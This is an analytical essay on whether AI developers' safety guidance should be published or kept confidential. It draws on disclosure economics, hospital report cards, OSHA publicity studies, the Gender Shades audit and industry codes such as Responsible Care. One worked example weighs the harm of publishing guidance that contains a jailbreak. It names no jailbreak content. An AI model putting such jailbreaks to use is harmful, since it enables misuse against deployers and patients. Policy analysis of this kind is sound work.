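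Outright attackers are a harder case, because even good news about defences can help them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal this publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI has an incentive to say so, because this deters the attacker. But the attacker can then treat silence as a sign of weakness, which leaves the defender worse off on average than if the AI had known nothing. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. By the same logic, a group of hospitals might reasonably agree not to publish any of their security test results, even excellent ones.

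### The disclosure argument

The attacker's reasoning about silence comes from a 1981 argument by two economists that sellers of good products will publish the facts without any law requiring it, and that other sellers will then have to follow. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

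Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and can withhold any of them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is as bad as it could be, so he discloses everything that matters.

The same reasoning applies to AI documentation. Suppose five developers sell similar tools with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If none of them publishes its score, hospitals expect the average, 0.7, so the two best developers gain by publishing. The average among the silent ones is now 0.6, so the developer with 0.7 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.55, and the developer with 0.6 publishes. Only the developer whose tool is no better than chance stays silent, and hospitals can infer its score from its silence. If real markets behaved like this, secrecy would hide very little, and nobody would need to require publication.

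The argument requires buyers to notice that information is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product might have an adverse effect that some customers do not know is possible. The firm is less likely to disclose the effect when more customers are unaware of it, because disclosure would only put those customers off. Similarly, a hospital that has never thought about dialysis patients will not penalize a developer for saying nothing about them.

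Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory game described in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and otherwise withheld it. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys one such tool in five years gets little of this feedback, and a patient gets less.

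A developer's claims can also be hard to verify. Grossman's buyers can count the apples, but a hospital may need a year of its own records to check an AUROC. Milgrom points out that his result also requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer can avoid reporting bad news by saying that it never tested the tool on dialysis patients, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that is true. They could treat the lack of a test as a bad sign, but that would also penalize an honest developer with a small budget.

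Even attentive readers can take in only a limited number of facts. Milgrom considers a buyer with this limit and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports as many facts as the buyer can absorb, choosing the most favourable. The buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he heard. But he doesn't learn what they are. A nurse in the same position would suspect that the tool has weaknesses without learning which patients it gets wrong, which she needs to know.

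Grossman proposes warranties as a remedy when buyers cannot verify quality. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns gives buyers reason to doubt its quality. A developer could similarly keep its testing methods secret but agree to pay when its tool fails in a use that its guidance allows. This could make confidential guidance more reliable if the failure is visible and the contract pays the person harmed. If the developer compensates only the hospital, the patient's family gains nothing directly.

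The disclosure argument also doesn't cover the family, because it is about buyers. It explains why a developer might show its documentation to a hospital that is considering a purchase, but not why the developer would show it to anyone else.

### Voluntary codes as clubs

The disclosure argument concerns a firm that speaks for its own product. When several firms adopt a joint code, outsiders also have to judge whether each member follows it. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, by the political scientists Prakash and Potoski, analyses voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members bear the cost of actions that benefit the public, such as polluting less than the law allows. In return they share the club's reputation, which non-members cannot use. A firm will join if that reputation is worth more to it than the cost of following the rules.

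A company could save even more by joining the club and ignoring its rules. Prakash and Potoski call this shirking, and suggest that clubs can prevent it with outside audits, compulsory disclosure of the findings, and sanctions for members who shirk. These checks depend on each other. If only the club's own staff see an audit, only they can act on it, and an industry association may be reluctant to punish members whose fees fund it. Publishing the audit lets customers and journalists react even when the club does not.

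Confidentiality can apply to a club's code or to its audit results. If the code is secret, outsiders cannot distinguish a strict club from a lax one, so strictness does little for the members' reputation. Potoski and Prakash (2013) also warn in *Green Clubs* that a club's sponsors may build a reputation for strict standards and then quietly dilute them, because reputations change slowly. This is much easier when the public has never seen the code.

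Clubs can reassure outsiders without making everything public. According to Potoski and Prakash, one forestry programme has a review board of 18 independent experts. The body behind ISO 14001 will change a standard only if two-thirds of the members who took part in developing it and three-quarters of all voting members agree. An AI industry body could adopt either arrangement for a confidential code, although the public would have to trust the board or the voters.

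*Regulation by Reputation* (Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash, 2016), a study of clubs for nonprofits, notes that monitoring and sanctions also make membership more expensive. Firms with the most to hide are the most likely to stay away from a club that publishes its audits, and they may also be the ones that would improve most by joining. Confidential audits could encourage them to join.

The theory assumes that members shirk because they benefit from it. Potoski and Prakash discuss two other possibilities. Small firms may break the rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them, in which case publishing their failures would embarrass them without helping. Or firms may follow rules mainly because their peers consider it proper conduct, in which case private discussion among engineers could do more than publicity.

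The evidence is also less clear-cut than the theory. *Covenants with weak swords* finds that sites certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than other sites did, even though the standard has weak monitoring and sanctions. For *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), GPSA, a World Bank partnership that promotes public accountability, looked at 11 reviews of research on transparency and accountability. It found plenty of argument that sanctions could be effective, but limited evidence that they were key.

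### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which of these mechanisms matter most. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Fifty hospitals use the tool described at the beginning of this section, and each has a 0.02 chance of spotting the flaw about dialysis patients. If they look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 0.64. Publication adds 500 outside readers, who are less well placed to spot the flaw and have a 0.005 chance each. The chance that somebody finds it rises to 1 − (0.98^50 × 0.995^500), or 0.97.

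Suppose the developer fixes 40% of the flaws found in private and 80% of those found in public. The chance that a flaw is found and fixed is then 0.64 × 0.4, or 0.26, if the guidance is confidential, and 0.97 × 0.8, or 0.78, if it is public. Now suppose that publication sometimes leads the writers to omit the hazard, and that nobody corrects the omission. Publication loses its advantage only if this happens more than about 67% of the time, because 0.78 × 0.33 is roughly 0.26.

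Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Repair if confidential | Repair if public | Omission rate at which publication loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.25 | 0.78 | 67% |
| Developer fixes 40% of found flaws either way | 0.25 | 0.39 | 34% |
| The 500 outsiders are worth only 10 independent readers | 0.25 | 0.52 | 51% |
| Both of these changes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 3% |
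| The 50 hospitals are worth only 5 independent readers | 0.04 | 0.74 | 95% |

In this example, the higher repair rate matters more than the extra readers. If publication doubled the repair rate without adding readers, the chance of a repair would be 0.51, compared with 0.39 if it added readers without changing the repair rate. A regulator that could make developers fix flaws reported in private would therefore achieve much of the benefit of publication.

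The calculation also assumes that readers search independently, which is unlikely. If 500 people all rely on the same ten experts' reading of the guidance, they count as about ten readers, and the chance of finding the flaw barely rises, from 0.64 to 0.65. But if all fifty hospitals leave the checking to the same five consultants, the flaw will probably go unfound while the guidance is private, and outside readers become much more valuable. Whether the new readers know different things matters more than how many there are.

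The 67% figure also depends on the developer writing only one document. If the developer gives hospitals a full version and the public a shortened one, hospitals can still find flaws in the parts the public does not see. Publication is then better than secrecy at any omission rate below 100%, unless fear of leaks or lawsuits makes the developer cut the full version too.

Publication can do more harm than good if it also enables misuse. In the basic example, publication raises the chance of a repair by 52 percentage points. If an unrepaired flaw does 100 units of harm, publication prevents 52 of them on average. Now suppose the guidance also contains a jailbreak that could do 1,000 units of harm, and that publication raises the chance of someone using it from 10% to 30%. This adds 200 units of expected harm, so publishing nothing would be better than publishing everything. The developer could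 instead publish the advice on dialysis and withhold the jailbreak, which would keep the whole benefit without the added harm.

The case for secrecy depends on how much publication would increase the risk of misuse, and AI may be making that increase smaller. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI makes the search for flaws almost free, attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it. Defenders then have a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers do not. If attackers would have used the jailbreak 28% of the time anyway, publishing it adds only 20 units of harm, and publication is again the better choice. This reasoning does not apply to information that attackers could not work out for themselves, such as a hospital's security passwords.

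### Predictions

These mechanisms have different consequences, which evidence can check.

- If reputation is what makes organisations improve, those whose results become public should improve more than those that receive the same results in private, which researchers have tested on hospitals. If both groups improve equally, the information itself was enough.
- If club theory is right, public codes without audits or sanctions should often fail, and a confidential code with strict outside audits could do better than they do. Public and confidential codes that fail equally often would point to enforcement as the main problem.
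- If buyers read silence as bad news, companies should disclose nearly everything that they can cheaply prove. If buyers don't notice silence, companies should publish favourable facts, skip the others, and disclose more when somebody starts keeping a public list of what is missing.
- If confidentiality protects errors, outside tests should find AI tools performing below their developers' figures more often than above them, and the gap should shrink after the documentation becomes public. A gap alone proves little, because a tool can do worse in a new hospital simply because the patients are different.
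- When confidential guidance leaks, a developer may quickly withdraw a rule that its staff had known about for months, which suggests that it lacked pressure. If outsiders find a mistake that nobody inside had noticed, it lacked readers.
- If candour depends on confidentiality, private reports should describe hazards that public reports on the same systems leave out, and documents should become vaguer or more cluttered with warnings once their authors expect to publish them.

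## Experiments comparing public with private reporting

A researcher could isolate the effect of publicity by giving two similar groups the same information about their performance and publishing it for only one. Nobody appears to have done this with AI guidance. Researchers have come fairly close with hospital ratings and workplace inspections, and a rougher comparison exists for face-analysis software. In all three settings, performance improved after failings became public. But a study of heart surgery found that publication also led some providers to avoid the sickest patients.

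### Hospital ratings in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001, the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report, *QualityCounts*, rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications. It covered surgery and other care in general, and gave ratings for hip and knee surgery, cardiac care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals first, so readers could easily see which ones were doing badly. The report ran as an insert in the Madison newspaper, and employers mailed it to their staff.

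Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around this report. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. They then excluded seven hospitals with inadequate data, which left 115. (Their table of hospital characteristics covers slightly fewer: 24 with a public report, 41 with a private one and 46 with none.)

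The 24 hospitals in the public report were included because of their location, so only the comparison between private reports and no reports is randomised. The public-report hospitals were similar to the others in size and past performance, but a coalition of employers was already pressing them about quality, which may have made them more responsive. Both they and the private-report hospitals received the same detailed account of their own performance, though the private version contained less about other hospitals. Any difference in how the two groups behaved is therefore unlikely to be due to hospitals not knowing their own results.

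The researchers surveyed hospital managers about nine months after the release. They then examined the hospitals' results over two years in a follow-up paper, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005).

| Outcome | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
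| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with low obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The figures for haemorrhage are the most striking, because hospitals saw it as a major reason for their low obstetric scores. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those with public reports, but far fewer acted. In the previous section's worked example, a developer fixes 40% of the flaws found in private and 80% of those found in public. The gap between the two groups of hospitals is even larger, although starting an improvement programme is easier than fixing the problem.

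Managers may also have exaggerated, since those whose hospitals had just looked bad in the newspaper had a reason to tell researchers that work was under way. Response rates differed too, from 75% in the public group to 52% in the group with no report. The follow-up is more convincing because it used patient outcomes. About a third of the public-report hospitals improved significantly in obstetrics and 5% got worse, while about a quarter of the private-report hospitals improved and 14% got worse.

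However, a second analysis adjusted for hospital size and differences in the variance of scores, and found no significant difference between public and private reports. Both groups improved more than the hospitals with no report. Hibbard and colleagues traced the discrepancy to one large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. When they left it out, the average improvement was 0.69 for public reports, 0.37 for private reports and 0.10 for no report, and all the differences were significant.

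Leaving out an inconvenient hospital after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion. It seems safer to treat the results with and without it as a range. Compared with no report, a public report may have produced roughly twice the gain of a private one, or only the same gain.

The randomised comparison gives some support to confidential feedback. Private reports did better than no reports in the adjusted analysis, whether or not the large hospital was included. But they made no visible difference among hospitals that started with poor obstetric scores, which were the ones that most needed to improve.

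Some of the measured improvement could also come from better paperwork. The ratings were based on hospitals' own discharge records, and when the researchers asked managers in the public group how their scores would improve, 15% said only through changes in how staff coded the records. Hospitals named in the newspaper had the strongest reason to make such changes.

#### Reputation without lost customers

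Patients did not leave the hospitals with bad ratings. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital discharges from the year before and the year after the report and found no significant shift in market share. Only 10% of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the two years after its release. Switching hospitals was unusually hard in this area because more than 85% of doctors worked with a single hospital, so patients would usually have had to change doctors too.

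The report did affect what people thought. Before its release, 40% of respondents could name a poorly rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, and two years later the figure was 46%. Managers had expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share. They also disliked it. Respondents from public-report hospitals rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, and those from the worst-scoring hospitals were the most dismissive, but they still started improvement programmes.

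Hardly any patients will choose a hospital by comparing the documentation of its predictive models, but the Wisconsin results suggest that publication could still put pressure on a hospital or developer through its reputation. Hibbard and colleagues think this pressure depends on wide distribution, the expectation of another report within a year or two, and a format that makes the best and worst performers obvious. A technical PDF on a developer's website would have none of these features.

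### Press releases about workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the rule. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer fined $41,000 was much more likely to get bad publicity than one fined $39,000, even though their workplaces were probably about equally dangerous.

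*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimates the effect of publicity by comparing employers just above the cutoff with those just below it, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The employers were not assigned at random, but those close to the cutoff fell on one side or the other largely by chance. Johnson tested this in a 2017 draft. Employers did not bunch just below the cutoff, those on either side had similar histories, and the effect disappeared when Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs.

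Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so managers at these workplaces were the most likely to read about a neighbour's fine and worry that they would be fined too.

#### The size of the effect

The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. According to Johnson's online appendix, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspections near an employer just above the cutoff found 0.40 fewer violations on average than inspections near one just below it. If the additional press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without publicity.

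The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.64. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer violations, less than a fifth of the average, to a reduction larger than the total number. The effect is also smaller over a larger area, with a press release reducing violations by about 30% within 50 kilometres. In the draft, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other industries at any distance.

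In the draft, an employer's fine just above the cutoff also reduced injuries at nearby workplaces. Over three years, these workplaces had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalisation of at least three workers, a drop equal to 47% of the comparison group's average.

Johnson concludes that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The 2017 draft put the figure at "at least 40", but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres. A rough calculation for the larger area comes close to the published number. The appendix includes about 340 later inspections within 50 kilometres of each fined employer. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), one inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. A 30% reduction in violations across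 340 inspected workplaces is therefore equivalent to 340 × 30/48, or about 213 inspections.

This number is large partly because publicity is effective, but also because OSHA's inspections were a weak deterrent. Fines were low, and most workplaces could expect to go years without a visit. A press release would replace far fewer inspections if the regulator visited often and could impose large fines.

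#### Why employers responded

The effect depended on workers' bargaining power. In areas where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres. Where unions were weak, it had essentially no effect. Johnson argues that employers improve safety to avoid costly reactions from workers, who may quit, demand higher pay or press for better conditions after bad publicity. Workers with little bargaining power may read the same article but be unable to act on it.

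Nearby employers also improved about as much on rules the publicised firm had followed as on rules it had broken. If they had been using the press releases to learn which violations OSHA cared about, they should have improved mostly on the rules that firm had broken.

Anyone could have found the violations of employers below the cutoff on OSHA's website, where Johnson downloaded them. The study therefore compares information that a regulator sent to newspapers with information in a public database that few people read. This is evidence against the idea that disclosure alone creates accountability. When developers start entering instructions for high-risk AI systems in the EU's database, the effect may depend on whether anyone points out those instructions to the people they concern.

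In a later study of the same agency, *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that publicity brought the regulator more information from employees. They examined 554 OSHA press releases issued between 2003 and 2023, comparing counties where OSHA publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the fine was too small for a press release. After a press release, employees in the same county and industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips about unsafe workplaces. The average county and industry had 0.79 tips a month beforehand, so the increase was 0.72 tips over six months.

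The additional tips concerned the kind of violation described in the press release, while tips on other subjects did not increase significantly. Workers seem to have learned what counted as a violation and recognised it in their own workplaces. OSHA carried out about 14% more inspections as a result, and injuries fell over the next two years. But tips rose significantly only when a news outlet covered the press release, and mainly when the release mentioned that workers could report violations. The increase disappeared after about six months.

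The two studies are compatible because managers and workers can react differently to the same article. A manager may mostly learn that bad publicity is possible, while a worker may learn that a missing guardrail is illegal and that there is someone to report it to.

### Face-analysis products named in an audit

The best-known comparison involving AI, now mainly of historical interest, began with *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that labelled faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published it in early 2018. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

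The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In August 2018, every company's product had its highest error rate for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
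| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified the sex of 31.4% of darker-skinned women, close to the error rates of IBM and Megvii a year earlier.

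This comparison is weaker evidence for naming companies than it appears, because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos. Without those results, nobody can tell whether these two companies improved less than the named companies or started from a worse position. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name.

The study also did not include a company that was told its results would stay secret, which would have been the right comparison. The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage, and told them when the results would become public. Some or all of the companies might have fixed their products even if the results had stayed confidential, since a higher error rate on half the population is bad for business too.

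Kairos, one of the companies the original audit did not name, had responded to it publicly and so knew about the problem. Yet its product still had an error rate of 22.5% for darker-skinned women six months after the audit made the news. In Johnson's study, by contrast, employers near a publicised workplace improved quickly. Software companies may have needed more time to collect data and retrain their models, or they may have felt little pressure while the headlines were about other companies.

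Improvement on the published test also had limits. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. IBM's figure was lower because the company counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. The audit led to fixes for the fault it measured, but related faults remained common across the industry.

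In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also retire the feature that inferred a person's gender. The audit had given campaigners and members of Congress evidence to cite before the companies acted, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the protests.

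### Surgeon report cards

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon, in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons usually know things about a patient that the adjustment misses. A surgeon who wants a better rating can decline to operate on people who look likely to die.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a surgeon can lower their death rate by turning away risky patients. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and ten have a 20% chance. The expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away those ten, it falls to 2%, although the surgeon is no more skilful and ten people have lost an operation that might have saved them.

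Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this by comparing elderly heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. They followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. A study of surgical patients alone would have missed those whom surgeons turned away.

They found that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients. Publication did improve the matching of patients with hospitals, but on balance, spending went up and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

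The contrast with Wisconsin may be partly due to the type of care. A surgeon can find reasons not to perform a planned operation, while a maternity ward can hardly turn away a woman in labour. Publication is more dangerous when the organisation being assessed can choose its cases. However, the surgery study had no group that received private reports, so it cannot show how much of the benefit confidential feedback would have produced without the harm.

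AI developers and deployers can often choose which cases their tools are used for. If a hospital had to publish the accuracy of the overnight-risk tool from the previous section, it could stop using the tool for dialysis patients. That would be the right decision if the tool misjudges these patients and nurses check them more often instead, but the wrong one if the tool was helping them a little and the hospital only wanted a better average. A developer could similarly add "not intended for patients with kidney disease" to its guidance and leave those patients out of its published figures.

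### From published results to published guidance

These studies all concern publishing results or violations, not guidance on what people should do. Publishing guidance would protect a dialysis patient from the overnight-risk tool's bad advice only if an outsider noticed the mistake, the developer corrected it, and nurses followed the corrected version.

These studies provide little evidence that outsiders would find errors in published guidance. In each study, experts identified the poor performers before the public heard about them. Statisticians rated the hospitals, inspectors cited the employers, and auditors tested the software. A newspaper reader can understand "worse than expected" without medical training, but advice to check less often on low-scoring patients looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know about the problem with dialysis.

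The evidence is better for the claim that publicity makes organisations act on a problem someone has already identified. The Wisconsin survey and the OSHA studies both suggest this, and the face-analysis audit shows that AI developers can respond quickly. But the effect may not be as large for a software vendor with a few hundred hospital customers, because patients may never have heard of the vendor and have nothing like a union to bargain with it.

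It is harder to judge whether publication would make nurses more likely to follow the guidance. The closest evidence comes from Heese and Leonelli, who found that workers who learned what counted as a violation reported more violations of that kind. A nurse or a patient's relative who had read the guidance might similarly notice that a ward was ignoring it. But the workers could report to an agency that could inspect and fine their employer, whereas complaints about a hospital's use of a predictive tool would often go to the hospital itself.

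These studies also cannot test whether publicity makes authors less candid. Hospitals had to keep discharge records, and OSHA's inspectors recorded their findings, so the organisations under scrutiny had much less control over what the public learned than a developer has over its own guidance.

EU law may soon allow a more direct comparison, because developers will have to publish the instructions for hiring tools but not those for AI in medical devices. Researchers could measure how often developers correct each set of instructions. Medical devices already face stricter rules than hiring software, though, so a difference in correction rates would not necessarily be caused by publication. The revenue threshold in California's disclosure law resembles OSHA's cutoff, but too few frontier developers are near it for Johnson's method to work. In a cleaner test, a regulator or large vendor would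 publish the guidance for a randomly chosen half of its tools and count the corrections to both halves.

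## Studies of voluntary codes and checklists

Voluntary codes and checklists resemble AI safety guidance more than hospital ratings do, because they tell people what to do. Most of the ones researchers have studied were public, and several still changed very little. Either nobody outside the organisation checked whether people followed them, or the checks covered only paperwork. Confidential codes are usually voluntary and unaudited too, so when one fails, secrecy may not be the reason.

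### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The code has ten principles and originally had more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport.

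The code left many decisions to each company. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for doing badly, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. An AI industry body could face the same limits.

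The public could read the code but for years could not find out how well any particular member followed it. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how this changed up to 2000. The association rewrote the rules in 2002.

| Period | Outside checks | Who could see a member's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1995 | None at first; an optional review from 1994 | A consultant, who gave the association only the totals |
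| 1996–2002 | Optional review by industry managers and outsiders, including a local resident; the company owned the report | A board committee learned which members were lagging; from 1998 each member publicly reported progress on at least one goal it had set itself; in 2000 all members received a ranking |
| From 2003 | Certification by independent auditors, launched in 2005 and compulsory by the end of 2007 | The public, for selected results |

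Outsiders had one other source of information. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. A neighbour could look up what a plant released, but not whether its managers had followed the code.

#### Pollution before compulsory certification

King and Lenox used these figures to compare members with non-members at 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

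Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of annual changes, 0.40. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test has little power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

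They also found that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the code began, and members' by about 2. One explanation is that membership shielded companies from campaigners, who turned their attention to companies outside the association. Another is that members had reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the companies that find it hardest to clean up are the keenest to join, members will improve slowly even if the code helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this problem in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure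 on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, with a somewhat smaller sample, they found no change on average in most of their models and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The evidence that the code did not reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

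#### Accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same base. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

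The study reports a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants for accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the code, almost twice the reduction for accidents in general. The larger estimate is somewhat suspect, because it is hard to see how both can be right unless they rest on different definitions or samples. But all the estimates show a reduction.

If the code did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, secrecy cannot fully explain its failures, because companies graded themselves on both and outsiders could not see either set of grades. A likelier explanation is that accidents and pollution harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers have good reason to take a competitor's advice on preventing one, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. By the same reasoning, we would expect AI developers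 to act more readily on private advice about protecting their models from theft than on private advice about protecting a clinic's patients from bad answers.

#### After certification became compulsory

King and Lenox argued that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company is doing. They cited the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which a government regulator backed. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The two academics could do the research only because plant emissions were public.

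According to Bulk Transporter's *ACC board authorizes Responsible Care changes* (2002), the association's board adopted independent certification and the annual publication of each company's results together. The reform is therefore not a good test of openness, because the effects of publication can't easily be separated from those of certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

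Two things may explain why outside audits did not fix the weak code. The auditors certified a company's management system, and the standard set no emissions target for plants. The law had also come to require non-members to do much of what members had promised. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of the 2019 paper (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013).

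The two studies provide even less evidence about the effect of publication. The association planned to start publishing results in 2003, so part of any effect would fall in the "before" period. And publishing a company's emissions cannot achieve much if the EPA has already been publishing them for 15 years.

Anyone can now look up an American Chemistry Council member's chemical releases, transport incidents, worker injuries, water use and emissions of two common air pollutants for the past three years. The council does not verify these figures, according to its *Individual Member Company Performance Reporting*. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members as a group have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017, relative to output. Nobody can tell how much of this cut is due to Responsible Care without the same figure for non-members. In King and Lenox's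 data, toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, including at companies that had never joined.

### Self-policing and government inspections

A company may promise to police itself only to look responsible. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which companies kept the promise. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 that had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the EPA.

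Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that signs up to get out of trouble with a regulator has achieved its aim once it has signed, but expecting regular inspections gives a company a continuing reason to keep its records straight.

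Sites with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the sites with the most to fix. A hospital that has repeatedly ignored the guidance for its predictive tools would be a bad candidate for a self-assessment scheme.

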